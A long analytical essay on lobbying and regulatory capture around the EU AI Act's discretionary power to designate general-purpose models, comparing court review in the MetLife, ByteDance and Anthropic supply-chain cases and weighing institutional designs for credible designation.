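Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025 to influence EU technology rules, according to the Dutch research group SOMO in *Innovation or irrelevance*. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory calculated in *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year were with industry. A later figure for 2023 was lower, at 77%, probably because the first did not cover the whole year.

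These figures measure effort and access, not what officials would have decided without lobbying. Companies also wanted different things. Google and Microsoft argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that use AI for risky purposes, but a small firm that builds a hiring tool on Google's model would prefer that Google bear those duties.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues' *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) is an early study of lobbying methods. It is based on 17 interviews from January and February 2024, mostly with Americans in government, research and civil society. Three interviewees worked at EU think tanks and one at a British think tank. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the study lacks the companies' own account.

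| Channel | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for instance by warning of a race with China | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding and shaping academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The social or intellectual status of company experts | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had. Their main fear was corrosive capture, meaning weak regulation or none. Only three discussed using regulation to hold back competitors.

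In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The list is useful, but the count is weak evidence of how common capture is, which Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure. A quarter of the articles came from a collection the researchers had compiled on capture. Lobbying appeared in 40% of those but in only 3% of the rest, which came from Reuters. Assigning mechanisms to articles also took a lot of judgment. Before discussing their differences, the two readers of each article chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

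### How the designation power entered the AI Act

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no special rules for general-purpose models. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the proposal followed EU product-safety law, which assumes that a product has a specific purpose. A model that can write poems, computer code and job adverts does not fit that assumption well. Lawmakers could try to treat such models as "high-risk" products or write separate rules for them.

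OpenAI opposed the first option. Three of its staff met Commission officials in June 2022, and in September it sent a seven-page paper to the Commission and the member governments, as Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. In it, OpenAI objected to an amendment that would have made an AI system high-risk if it generated text or images that people could mistake for human work. The Parliament's text of June 2023 did not contain the amendment and put "foundation models" in a separate category with fewer duties. OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported this, and that it had written the paper at policymakers' request.

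The second dispute was over whether the separate rules should be binding. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, arguing that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself (Rinke, *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*). The codes would have carried no sanctions, at least at first. Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the Parliament's negotiators, told Brussels Signal that self-regulation was not enough to address the concerns about these models.

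Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* describes how the French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha pressed their governments to resist binding rules. Cédric O, a Mistral shareholder who had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022 and was close to President Macron, handled the company's lobbying in Brussels.

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks.

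| Text | Which models had special duties | Did anyone have to designate a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | None | No |
| Member governments' position, December 2022 | General-purpose systems that could serve a high-risk use | No |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | All foundation models | No |
| French, German and Italian paper, November 2023 | Foundation models, through codes of conduct | No |
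| Final Act, 2024 | All general-purpose models, with much heavier duties for those with systemic risk | Yes, for models below the compute threshold |

The Parliament's version needed no designation because providers of all foundation models would have had to assess and reduce their models' risks. Once negotiators limited those duties to the most capable models, they needed a way to identify them. They chose a compute threshold and let the Commission add models that the threshold missed. Discretionary designation is therefore partly a product of the lobbying against broad duties.

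Lobbying over the threshold affects the power in a similar way. One of Wei's European interviewees said that companies had tried to raise the threshold and widen the exemption for open-source models. If the threshold had been raised tenfold, to 10^26 operations, models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations would have escaped the automatic presumption. The Commission could still have designated them, but only case by case, which would have given companies many more decisions to lobby against.

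Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) says that Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the large American companies "successfully captured the policy-making process". The companies' own documents and public statements are good evidence of their lobbying and its aims. How far the law shifted is less clear, because the answer depends on which earlier text the final Act is compared with. The Act is weaker than the Parliament's text for most models, much stronger than the three governments' paper, and stronger than the Commission's first proposal.

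The cause is also uncertain. France and Germany wanted successful AI companies of their own, and would probably have listened to Mistral and Aleph Alpha whoever ran their lobbying. One could also reasonably think that strict duties for a few powerful models serve the public better than moderate duties for all models. The companies clearly had influence, but the public evidence does not meet the strict test for capture. None of it appears to show a company asking for the features that make the designation power easy to leave unused, such as the word "may" or the lack of weights for the criteria in Annex XIII.

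### The code of practice

The Act left many details to a voluntary code of practice, which sets out how companies can meet their duties. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission drafted it between September 2024 and July 2025.

Developers had better access to these experts than anyone else. In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl reported that the AI Office admitted nearly 400 organisations to the process but held separate workshops for developers. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the workshops' invitation list. Other participants attended large online meetings, where they could not unmute themselves and had to submit questions in advance for a vote. These other groups did heavily outnumber developers, as Google complained. Jimmy Farrell, of the think tank Pour Demain, said the arrangement could count as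 a compromise, because the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society at all.

The best evidence of influence concerns discrimination. In confidential papers for member governments, Google and Microsoft argued in identical words for moving "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the risks that companies must assess to an optional list. The third draft made this change. A paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, proposed that checks on copyrighted data require only "reasonable efforts", and the third draft adopted that phrase too.

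This comes closer to passing the strict test than anything in the negotiations, because there is a request, a matching change and a statute to compare it with. But the statute supports both sides. It defines systemic risk to include harm to fundamental rights, which favours keeping discrimination on the compulsory list. It also requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which favours removing it, because a much weaker model can discriminate against job applicants. The drafters could have made the change because the second argument convinced them.

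Critics also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and another, the think tank CEPS, had the big technology companies as paying members. Euronews reported that campaigners prepared a complaint to the EU's Ombudsman in June 2025. The consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments, so they could have left out awkward points, but nobody has shown that they did. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest.

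Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access in the last weeks of drafting. The US government had also sent objections. Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said afterwards that developers had "obtained important concessions", but that the code's final text also contained important protections for fundamental rights and copyright (IAPP, *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*).

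By August 2025, 26 companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies had a strong bargaining position because the drafters had to offer enough to get them to sign. One campaigner said the code would be "a joke" without their signatures. Companies don't have this advantage with designation, since the Commission can designate a model without the developer's consent.

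The code did not change the criteria for designation or the AI Office's legal powers. It affects what a company must do once its model is in the class. It could still influence designation indirectly. The final code requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Officials who work with that list every day may pay less attention to a model whose main danger is something else, such as its very large number of users, even though reach is one of the criteria in Annex XIII.

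### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2025 the founders of Mistral and the German developer Black Forest Labs joined large companies such as Mercedes-Benz in an open letter, BeBeez reported. The letter asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act, covering both general-purpose models and high-risk uses such as hiring. The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule that August.

The companies got more of what they wanted on high-risk uses. In November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The Parliament and member governments agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. In its *EU Economic Blueprint* (2026), OpenAI welcomed the easing of timelines.

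After these amendments, the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026 still contained both the compute threshold and the Commission's power to designate models below it. In the omnibus, the Commission also proposed expanding the AI Office's role to include supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms. This could help with designation, because officials would learn more about how people use a model, but it could also spread a small staff over more work.

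| | Duties of general-purpose models | Powers of the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Final negotiations, 2023 | Heavy duties for the most capable models only | Supervision of general-purpose models, within the Commission |
| Code of practice, 2025 | Some risks and copyright checks became weaker between drafts | No change |
| Digital Omnibus, 2025–26 | Systemic-risk duties stayed in place | Proposal to add supervision of many AI systems |

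Birhane and colleagues cite the omnibus as a case of the Commission uncritically adopting industry's call for simpler rules. But the Commission had another reason to delay the high-risk rules, since the technical standards companies needed for them were late. Elected lawmakers also voted on the change, and Carpenter and Moss consider such deregulation less likely to be capture than a regulator quietly failing to apply the law.

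The standards could be a route for regulatory capture. Corporate Europe Observatory found in *Bias baked in* (2025) that technology companies dominate the European committees that write them, and one of Wei's interviewees suspected that some companies were deliberately slowing such work. Delaying the standards to get the law postponed would be strong evidence of intent, but one anonymous suspicion does not establish that companies did this.

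### Could incumbents or safety advocates capture the power?

Stigler's theory predicts that established companies will want regulation that hurts newcomers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies this to AI and warns that hasty safety laws may give dominant companies more power, because lawmakers depend on those companies for expertise.

Discretionary designation fits the theory better than the rest of the Act does. In a hypothetical example, systemic-risk duties costing €20 million a year would take 0.2% of revenue from a company earning €10 billion, but 20% from one earning €100 million. Most large developers already have these duties because their models are above the compute threshold. When the Commission designates a model below the threshold, it imposes the duties on a developer that used less compute and may be a cheaper rival. The large developers would therefore have good reason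 to send the AI Office evidence against such a model.

There is little sign so far that large AI companies have lobbied for rules that hold back their competitors. In Brussels, they have mostly asked for weaker rules for everyone. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, nevertheless says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors. An economist told Wei and colleagues that such barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. That argument became less convincing after DeepSeek trained a strong model for far less. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for government licences for the most powerful models, and in March 2025 the company urged the US government to consider banning models produced in China. OpenAI presented both proposals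 as safety or security measures, and they may have been, but they would also have suited its business.

Others make the opposite accusation, that people worried about AI catastrophes have captured the regulators. Carpenter and Moss accept that activists who value safety more than the public does can capture regulators. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that warns of extreme risks from AI, campaigned for binding rules on general-purpose models. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with the same risks, was paying for AI advisers in congressional offices.

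These groups acted openly and intended to change policy, so the dispute is again about the public interest. Birhane and colleagues cite a survey in which 72% of British respondents said that laws would make them more comfortable with AI. This suggests that the public wants regulation, but not that it shares the activists' priorities. The code's four compulsory risks are close to those priorities, and its drafters included Yoshua Bengio, who has often warned about loss of control. Removing discrimination from the compulsory list suited Google and Microsoft, but it was also compatible with a focus on catastrophes, so blaming one group for the change requires explaining why the other was not responsible.

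### Information, jobs and research money

A company can avoid designation without lobbying if officials never learn enough about its model to consider designating it. Annex XIII relies on a model's parameters, training data and compute, which the developer usually knows better than anyone else. Wei's interviewees pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. The developer of the American model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations could likewise publish only its most harmless test results. The AI Office can now demand information, but its officials need to know what to ask for.

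Regulators still need to talk to companies, because developers have seen how their models fail and some of what they tell officials will prevent badly designed tests. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a cryptocurrency exchange had sent former government cybercrime experts to a hearing, where they gave a mixture of "genuinely helpful information" and points that served the company. An official without similar expertise would find it hard to separate the two.

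Staff moves between government and AI companies create a similar problem. The top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader in the US Senate, became a public policy executive at Microsoft. One interviewee expected such moves to increase once AI rules took effect, because companies would value the people who had written the rules. An AI Office official who hopes to work for a developer might hesitate to designate its model. But the official might also be rigorous to impress future employers. A regulator that hired nobody with industry experience would also understand the models less well. EU rules require former officials to report new jobs for two years after they leave, and normally bar senior ones from lobbying their old colleagues for the first year.

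Research money could affect the experts who advise the AI Office. Academics often depend on companies for funding and computing power, and members of the scientific panel have to declare such support. Wei and colleagues note that companies can fund researchers who already agree with them, so they need not pay anyone to change their mind. Company funding does not silence every critic, since Birhane and colleagues presented their paper at a conference that, as they point out, large technology companies have sponsored. Funding may have more effect on which questions researchers can study. For example, testing whether a cheap model matches the best ones takes a lot of computing power, which a university laboratory may have to request from one of the developers.

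## What stops a discretionary designation from being arbitrary?

The main safeguard is that the authority must give reasons that a court can check. American and European judges both look for poor evidence and missing explanations, but not always equally closely. In 2026, two American courts reached opposite conclusions about the same AI company.

### What a defensible designation needs

If the Commission designated the American model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations and the developer demanded to know why, a good answer would depend on six things. EU law supplies most of them.

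| Element | What can go wrong without it | What EU law provides for a model below the compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Officials invent a test to fit the case | The list in Annex XIII, without weights |
| A stated standard of evidence | One official acts on a suspicion and another waits for proof | Nothing specific |
| A hearing | Officials rely on a mistake the company could have corrected | Normally at least ten working days to comment |
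| Reasons that answer the company's case | Nobody can tell whether officials considered its objections | A treaty duty to give reasons |
| Consistency across companies | A rival with a similar model escapes | The general principle of equal treatment |
| Review | Officials have little to fear from a bad decision | A lawsuit in the EU's General Court |

No standard of evidence is set for designation, so the official's choice of standard could by itself decide a case. Suppose tests suggest a 40% chance that a model is as capable as the most advanced ones. An official who requires only a serious possibility would designate it, but one who requires more than a 50% chance would not. The scientific panel's "reason to suspect" standard applies only to its alerts.

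The Commission also has to address the company's actual objections in its reasons. If the company says benchmark questions leaked into the training data and inflated the model's score, the Commission should explain why it still trusts the score, not just repeat the wording of Annex XIII.

### Why MetLife won

MetLife got far more than ten working days before it was designated. The Financial Stability Oversight Council told the company in July 2013 that it was under consideration. The council's staff then met with MetLife 12 times, and MetLife submitted more than 21,000 pages. After a hearing, the council voted 9–1 in December 2014 to designate MetLife and gave it an explanation of about 300 pages. MetLife sued, and a federal judge in Washington struck down the designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016).

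The law allowed Collyer to ask only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious". Under this standard, a judge must uphold a decision that has a rational basis, even one the judge disagrees with. Collyer found three faults serious enough for the decision to fail this standard.

The council had departed from its own 2012 guidance, which sorted its criteria into six categories. Three, including size, measured how much damage a company's collapse would do, and the other three, including heavy debt, measured how vulnerable the company was to financial trouble. In MetLife's case, the council used all six to measure damage and declined to assess how likely the company was to get into trouble. An agency may change its approach if it admits the change and gives good reasons. But the council's lawyers insisted that nothing had changed, so they did not explain the change that Collyer found.

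The council had also assumed losses without estimating them. Under its guidance, a threat had to be severe enough to inflict "significant damage on the broader economy". To show this, the council added up what other firms had at stake, but "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction," Collyer wrote. The council said, for example, that holders of $30.6 billion of MetLife-backed securities "could sustain losses", but not how much they would lose or how the losses would spread. It refused to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral, because creditors who sold it in a hurry could push down prices and hurt others. That is a reasonable worry, but the council had not estimated this effect either.

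The third fault was that the council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The year before, in *Michigan v. EPA*, the Supreme Court had ruled against the agency for ignoring costs when it decided that regulating power plants was "appropriate". Under FSOC's statute, the council must consider any "risk-related factors" it finds appropriate. MetLife argued that billions of dollars in new costs could make it more likely to fail, which would make cost a risk-related factor. The council never answered that argument.

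*MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious'* (Lambert, 2016) reports that Treasury Secretary Jack Lew strongly disagreed with the ruling. Lew said the court had imposed requirements that Congress never enacted. His criticism is strongest on cost, which was not among the ten specific factors Congress gave the council to consider. The Federal Reserve had also not yet written its rules for designated insurers, so nobody could confidently estimate what designation would cost.

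Collyer was enforcing the council's own promise to assess vulnerability, even if critics are right that the statute concerns the effects of a company's distress and not its likelihood. Critics can also point out that large financial firms often look safe until shortly before they fail. The council might have met Collyer's objection with a few paragraphs admitting that it had changed its approach and defending the change.

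The objection about losses is harder to satisfy. Losses in a panic depend on how many people panic, and the council warned that MetLife's approach would set an "unduly high and falsely precise" threshold. The council could still have published a rough range of losses and the assumptions behind it, and MetLife could then have challenged them.

The government appealed in April 2016. *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC*, by Dechert, a law firm that had represented the US Chamber of Commerce on MetLife's side, predicted that the appeal would probably outlast the members' time on the council. The appeals court heard the case that October but had not ruled when the Trump administration dropped the appeal. One trial judge's opinion does not bind other judges, so it remains open whether the statute requires the council to weigh costs.

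### How EU courts review a technical judgment

The developer of the American model would normally have about two months to ask the General Court in Luxembourg to annul the designation. The judges could annul the decision but not write a new one. Their grounds could be that it broke a procedural rule, misread the law, or was a "misuse of powers", which means using a power for a purpose other than the one lawmakers intended.

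The duty to give reasons requires the Commission to explain its decision clearly enough for the company to understand it and for judges to check it. A clear explanation based on bad evidence meets this duty, but the court may still annul the decision.

When EU judges review complex technical or economic assessments, they look for a "manifest error". This test is stricter than it sounds. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2005, in a case about a merger the Commission had blocked involving the packaging company Tetra Laval, that judges must check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, that it includes all the relevant information, and that it can support the conclusion.

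An older customs case closely resembles AI designation. The Technical University of Munich had imported an electron microscope from Japan and wanted an exemption from customs duty. The Commission refused because it thought a European manufacturer made an equivalent instrument. In 1991 the Court of Justice found the refusal invalid because the Commission had not shown that the members of its expert group knew the relevant sciences, the university had not been able to put its case to the group, and the Commission's reasons were inadequate. The court held that procedural guarantees are even more important when officials have wide discretion, and it did not decide whether the two microscopes were equivalent.

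If the Commission designated the American model on the scientific panel's advice, the developer could use this case to ask which panel members had tested the model and whether they had seen the developer's reply.

### ByteDance's challenge

The first court ruling on a designation under the Digital Markets Act came in 2024. ByteDance sued in November 2023, two months after the Commission designated it over TikTok, and got a judgment eight months later under a fast-track procedure (Pingen 2024, *DMA*). It had to comply with its new duties in the meantime because the court's president refused to suspend the designation.

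ByteDance was above the numerical thresholds, so it had to produce arguments that "manifestly" called into question the presumption against it. It said TikTok was a challenger to Meta and Google, not an entrenched platform. The General Court agreed that this had been true in 2018. But TikTok had since consolidated its position, even though both rivals had launched competing video services, according to IRIS Merlin's *Bytedance’s action dismissed by the CJEU*. The judges also rejected ByteDance's complaints about its hearing and about unequal treatment.

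The court found that the Commission had made "some errors" in assessing ByteDance's arguments, but that these did not affect whether the decision was lawful, according to the court's summary reprinted in Lawyers Week's *Digital Markets Act*. The judges examined the arguments in enough detail to find the errors, then considered whether correcting them would have changed the result.

The developer of a model below the compute threshold would be in a better position than ByteDance. No presumption would apply, so the Commission would have to show that the model was equivalent to the most advanced ones. An error in a key test result could then be decisive. The judgment gives little indication of how much evidence the court would require, because the Commission could rely mostly on the presumption created by the thresholds.

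### A security label after a public quarrel

In March 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, formally designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Unlike designation under the AI Act, this label restricts what the government buys and does not add safety duties. But here too, an official with wide discretion applied a loosely defined risk category to a named AI developer.

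The fullest public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked for a contract allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

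On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, the department would designate the company a risk, or declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal decision followed on 3 March.

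Emil Michael, an under secretary, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, and that the department would depend on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Michael also said that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations, and later said that the company's leaders had told the department to call them for permission if it needed an exception to the restrictions. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in one military operation.

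Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not kept up with AI's surveillance capabilities. The company said it could not see how the department used an installed model, and could not change the model or switch it off. It had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

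| | Law of 2010 | Law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage or manipulation counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocks the designation for the time being | 8 April: refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: the designation is unlawful | 25 September: the designation stands, by two votes to one |

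In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left only its claim that it could not trust the company. The 2010 law also requires the department to explain to Congress which milder measures it considered, but Hegseth's letters to Congress did not mention any. Anthropic received no notice or chance to respond before agencies began cutting it off.

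Lin also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. Michael's memorandum cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which someone who really feared sabotage is unlikely to have written.

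The appeals court saw the dispute very differently, holding that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had broken no limit in the 2018 law or the Constitution, because balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach."

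The difference between the laws explains part of the disagreement, because it is easier to show that "any person" might manipulate a system than that an adversary might. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. The judges also disagreed about how far to trust the government on security. The appeals court weighed the financial harm to one company against interfering with military purchases during a war when it refused to suspend the designation in April.

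Thayer (2026), supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the department to stop buying Claude, and nobody disputes that it may do so. But it does not explain why contractors had to stop all other business with Anthropic, and the government conceded that no statute authorised that order.

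Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026)), but the court does not appear to have decided by early December. For now, Anthropic has won its challenge to the designation under the 2010 law, but the one under the 2018 law remains in force. Officials can therefore keep a label that one court considers a punishment if another law defines the risk broadly enough.

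The EU's AI Act leaves less room for this, because every criterion in Annex XIII concerns the model or its use, not the developer's attitude. If the Commission designated a model because its developer had criticised the Commission, the General Court could annul the decision as a misuse of powers. But the developer would need evidence of the motive. American officials left plenty of such evidence in social media posts and a memorandum, but a more careful official would cite only the benchmarks.

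### Two models, three answers

Annex XIII assigns no weights to its criteria, so an official with a hidden motive may be able to get the result they want without misstating any facts. Suppose two models are both below the compute threshold. Model A is very capable but has few users, while Model B is less capable but extremely popular. Suppose also that the AI Office groups the criteria under three headings, scores each model from 0 to 100 under each heading, and designates any model whose weighted average is at least 60.

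| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Size, data and compute | 40 | 40 |
| Capabilities | 90 | 40 |
| Reach | 10 | 95 |
| Average if capabilities count for 60% and the others 20% each | **64** | 51 |
| Average if reach counts for 60% and the others 20% each | 32 | **73** |
| Average if all three count equally | 47 | 58 |

Only Model A is designated under the first set of weights, only Model B under the second, and neither under equal weights. If an American president threatened tariffs over Model A, officials could decide that reach mattered most. All their scores would be accurate, so judges looking for a manifest error might find none.

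Now suppose the Commission had published the first set of weights a year earlier. To spare Model A, officials would have to lower its capability score from 90 to 83 or less and defend the new score against test results that outsiders could reproduce. They could instead change the weights, but the new weights would apply to every model. Switching to the second set would spare Model A but lead to the designation of Model B, whose developer would ask for an explanation.

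Any rules the Commission publishes for how it will use its discretion would also constrain it. The Court of Justice has held that it cannot depart from such rules in a particular case without good reasons. Collyer held FSOC to its guidance in much the same way. Bank regulators already publish the weights they give their criteria. The score used to identify globally systemic banks gives 20% each to size, interconnectedness, complexity, cross-border activity and how hard the bank would be to replace.

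Even with published weights, somebody has to turn test results into scores, and a developer just below 60 could hold back a feature to stay there. An average also lets a low score offset a high one. The AI Act refers to capabilities *or* impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so a model as capable as Model A could arguably qualify even with hardly any users. Separate minimum scores for capabilities and reach might fit the law better than a single average, and the Commission could publish those in advance too.

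### When review becomes too strict

A court that demanded near certainty would prevent most wrongful designations, but also many justified ones. Suppose 30 of 100 models below the compute threshold are dangerous enough to qualify. Under lenient review, the Commission designates 28 of them and 25 harmless models. Under strict review, it designates only 12 dangerous models and 2 harmless ones.

Strict review therefore spares 23 harmless models but misses 16 additional dangerous ones. This is worthwhile only if wrongly designating a harmless model does more than about 70% as much damage as missing a dangerous one. Lenient review is better if designation costs a developer millions of euros in testing while a dangerous model could help someone attack a power grid, but strict review may be better if designation would drive small developers out of Europe and the dangers are mostly speculative.

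FSOC has made no designations since it lost to MetLife, but this does not show how much a strict court deters a regulator. The council had also made none in the 15 months before the ruling, and its political control has changed since.

Review also does little about wrongful inaction. EU law allows lawsuits over a failure to act, but such a lawsuit would probably fail here because the AI Act does not oblige the Commission to designate a model below the threshold. Officials who want to avoid losing in court therefore have a reason to do nothing, besides any fear of tariffs.

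Courts can reduce this problem by being strict about procedure and honesty but more lenient about predictions, as they were in the microscope case. The Commission could then designate the American model on a 40% chance that it matched the most advanced models, as long as it had said beforehand that 40% was enough, showed how it reached the figure and answered the developer's objections. If the figure later proved too high, the developer could ask for a reassessment after six months.

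## Which arrangements would make designation credible?

Courts can annul a bad designation but can rarely order a justified one. Whether companies expect an authority to use its power therefore depends mostly on who decides and what happens if that person does nothing. Lawmakers could arrange this in at least five ways, though EU and US constitutional law limits their choice.

### How much judgment can the EU hand to an agency?

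The EU's limit on delegating power dates from 1958. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private-law bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill and won. The High Authority had kept the right to refuse approval of the bodies' decisions, but the Court of Justice did not think that was enough. The Court restated the resulting Meroni doctrine in 2024. An EU institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers that judges can check strictly against objective criteria, but not discretion so wide that the other body ends up making economic policy.

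Simoncini (2025) adds that an institution must supervise the powers it delegates, and that the 1981 Romano judgment barred agencies from regulating. A strict reading of the doctrine would rule out an agency that designates AI models, because unweighted criteria leave much discretion.

The Court loosened the doctrine in 2014, in a case about short selling, where investors sell shares they do not own, hoping to buy them back for less. An EU law let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, restrict the practice in emergencies. Britain argued that this gave ESMA too much political discretion. According to European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014), the Court's adviser saw a need to balance the benefits of independent agencies against the risk of "uncontrollable centres of arbitrary power".

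The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014) upheld ESMA's power because so many conditions limited it. ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat that national authorities had failed to deal with. It had to consider listed effects, consult another body and review each measure at least every three months. The Commission could also specify the criteria in more detail. *Assessment ECJ Case C 270 12 and relevance for the SRM* (2014) notes that the Court also pointed to differences between ESMA and the bodies in Meroni.

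A December 2025 ruling is more directly relevant to designation. In February 2018 the US Treasury proposed to designate the Latvian bank ABLV a money-laundering concern. The bank could no longer make payments in dollars, and ten days later the European Central Bank (ECB) declared it failing or likely to fail. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, then decided by itself not to intervene.

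ABLV argued that the SRB had no power to make that decision, but the judges disagreed, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case law digest* (2026). Choosing how to rescue or break up a bank means balancing several public goals, so the Commission or the member governments must have the last word, but judging whether the legal conditions for intervention exist involves less discretion. However, the SRB's decision only ended a procedure, whereas designating an AI model imposes duties.

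An EU agency could therefore probably decide whether a model is as capable as the most advanced ones, provided lawmakers first set weights or minimum scores and replaced "may designate" with "shall designate". The agency probably could not decide whether a tariff threat is a good enough reason not to designate a model, because that means weighing trade against safety.

### What could the US Congress still do?

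Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress can no longer count on protecting the heads of a new AI body from dismissal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress can still require the Senate to confirm the heads, set a minimum number of members for any decision, demand more than a simple majority, and prescribe procedures. The Supreme Court has never questioned such general procedural rules, but they can slow an agency or stop it from acting at all.

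For AI designation, that drawback depends on what happens when the agency cannot act. If a five-member body needs four votes to designate a model, a president who wants to spare a company can dismiss two members, and the remaining three cannot designate any model. If the law instead designates every model that reaches a published test score, and the body needs four votes to grant an exemption, the same two dismissals would prevent any exemption. The company's model would then stay designated until the Senate confirmed replacements.

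Someone still has to run the test, and a president might be able to dismiss that person too. The Court left open whether a president may directly dismiss officials whom an agency's leaders appoint, such as a chief scientist who scores the models. Congress would also find it hard to correct a badly designed body later. Justice Neil Gorsuch observed that a president would probably veto a law that reduced an agency's power, so repeal could require a two-thirds vote in both houses.

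### An independent agency

EU agencies already designate technology companies under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a law on computer failures in finance. On 18 November 2025 three financial agencies, including ESMA, named 19 companies as critical suppliers. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft were among them, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025).

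ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the agencies decide which technology suppliers are critical. Financial firms report their technology contracts, and the agencies and national supervisors use these records to assess how much the financial system relies on each supplier and how easily others could replace it. The agencies then notify the companies they consider critical and read their replies before deciding.

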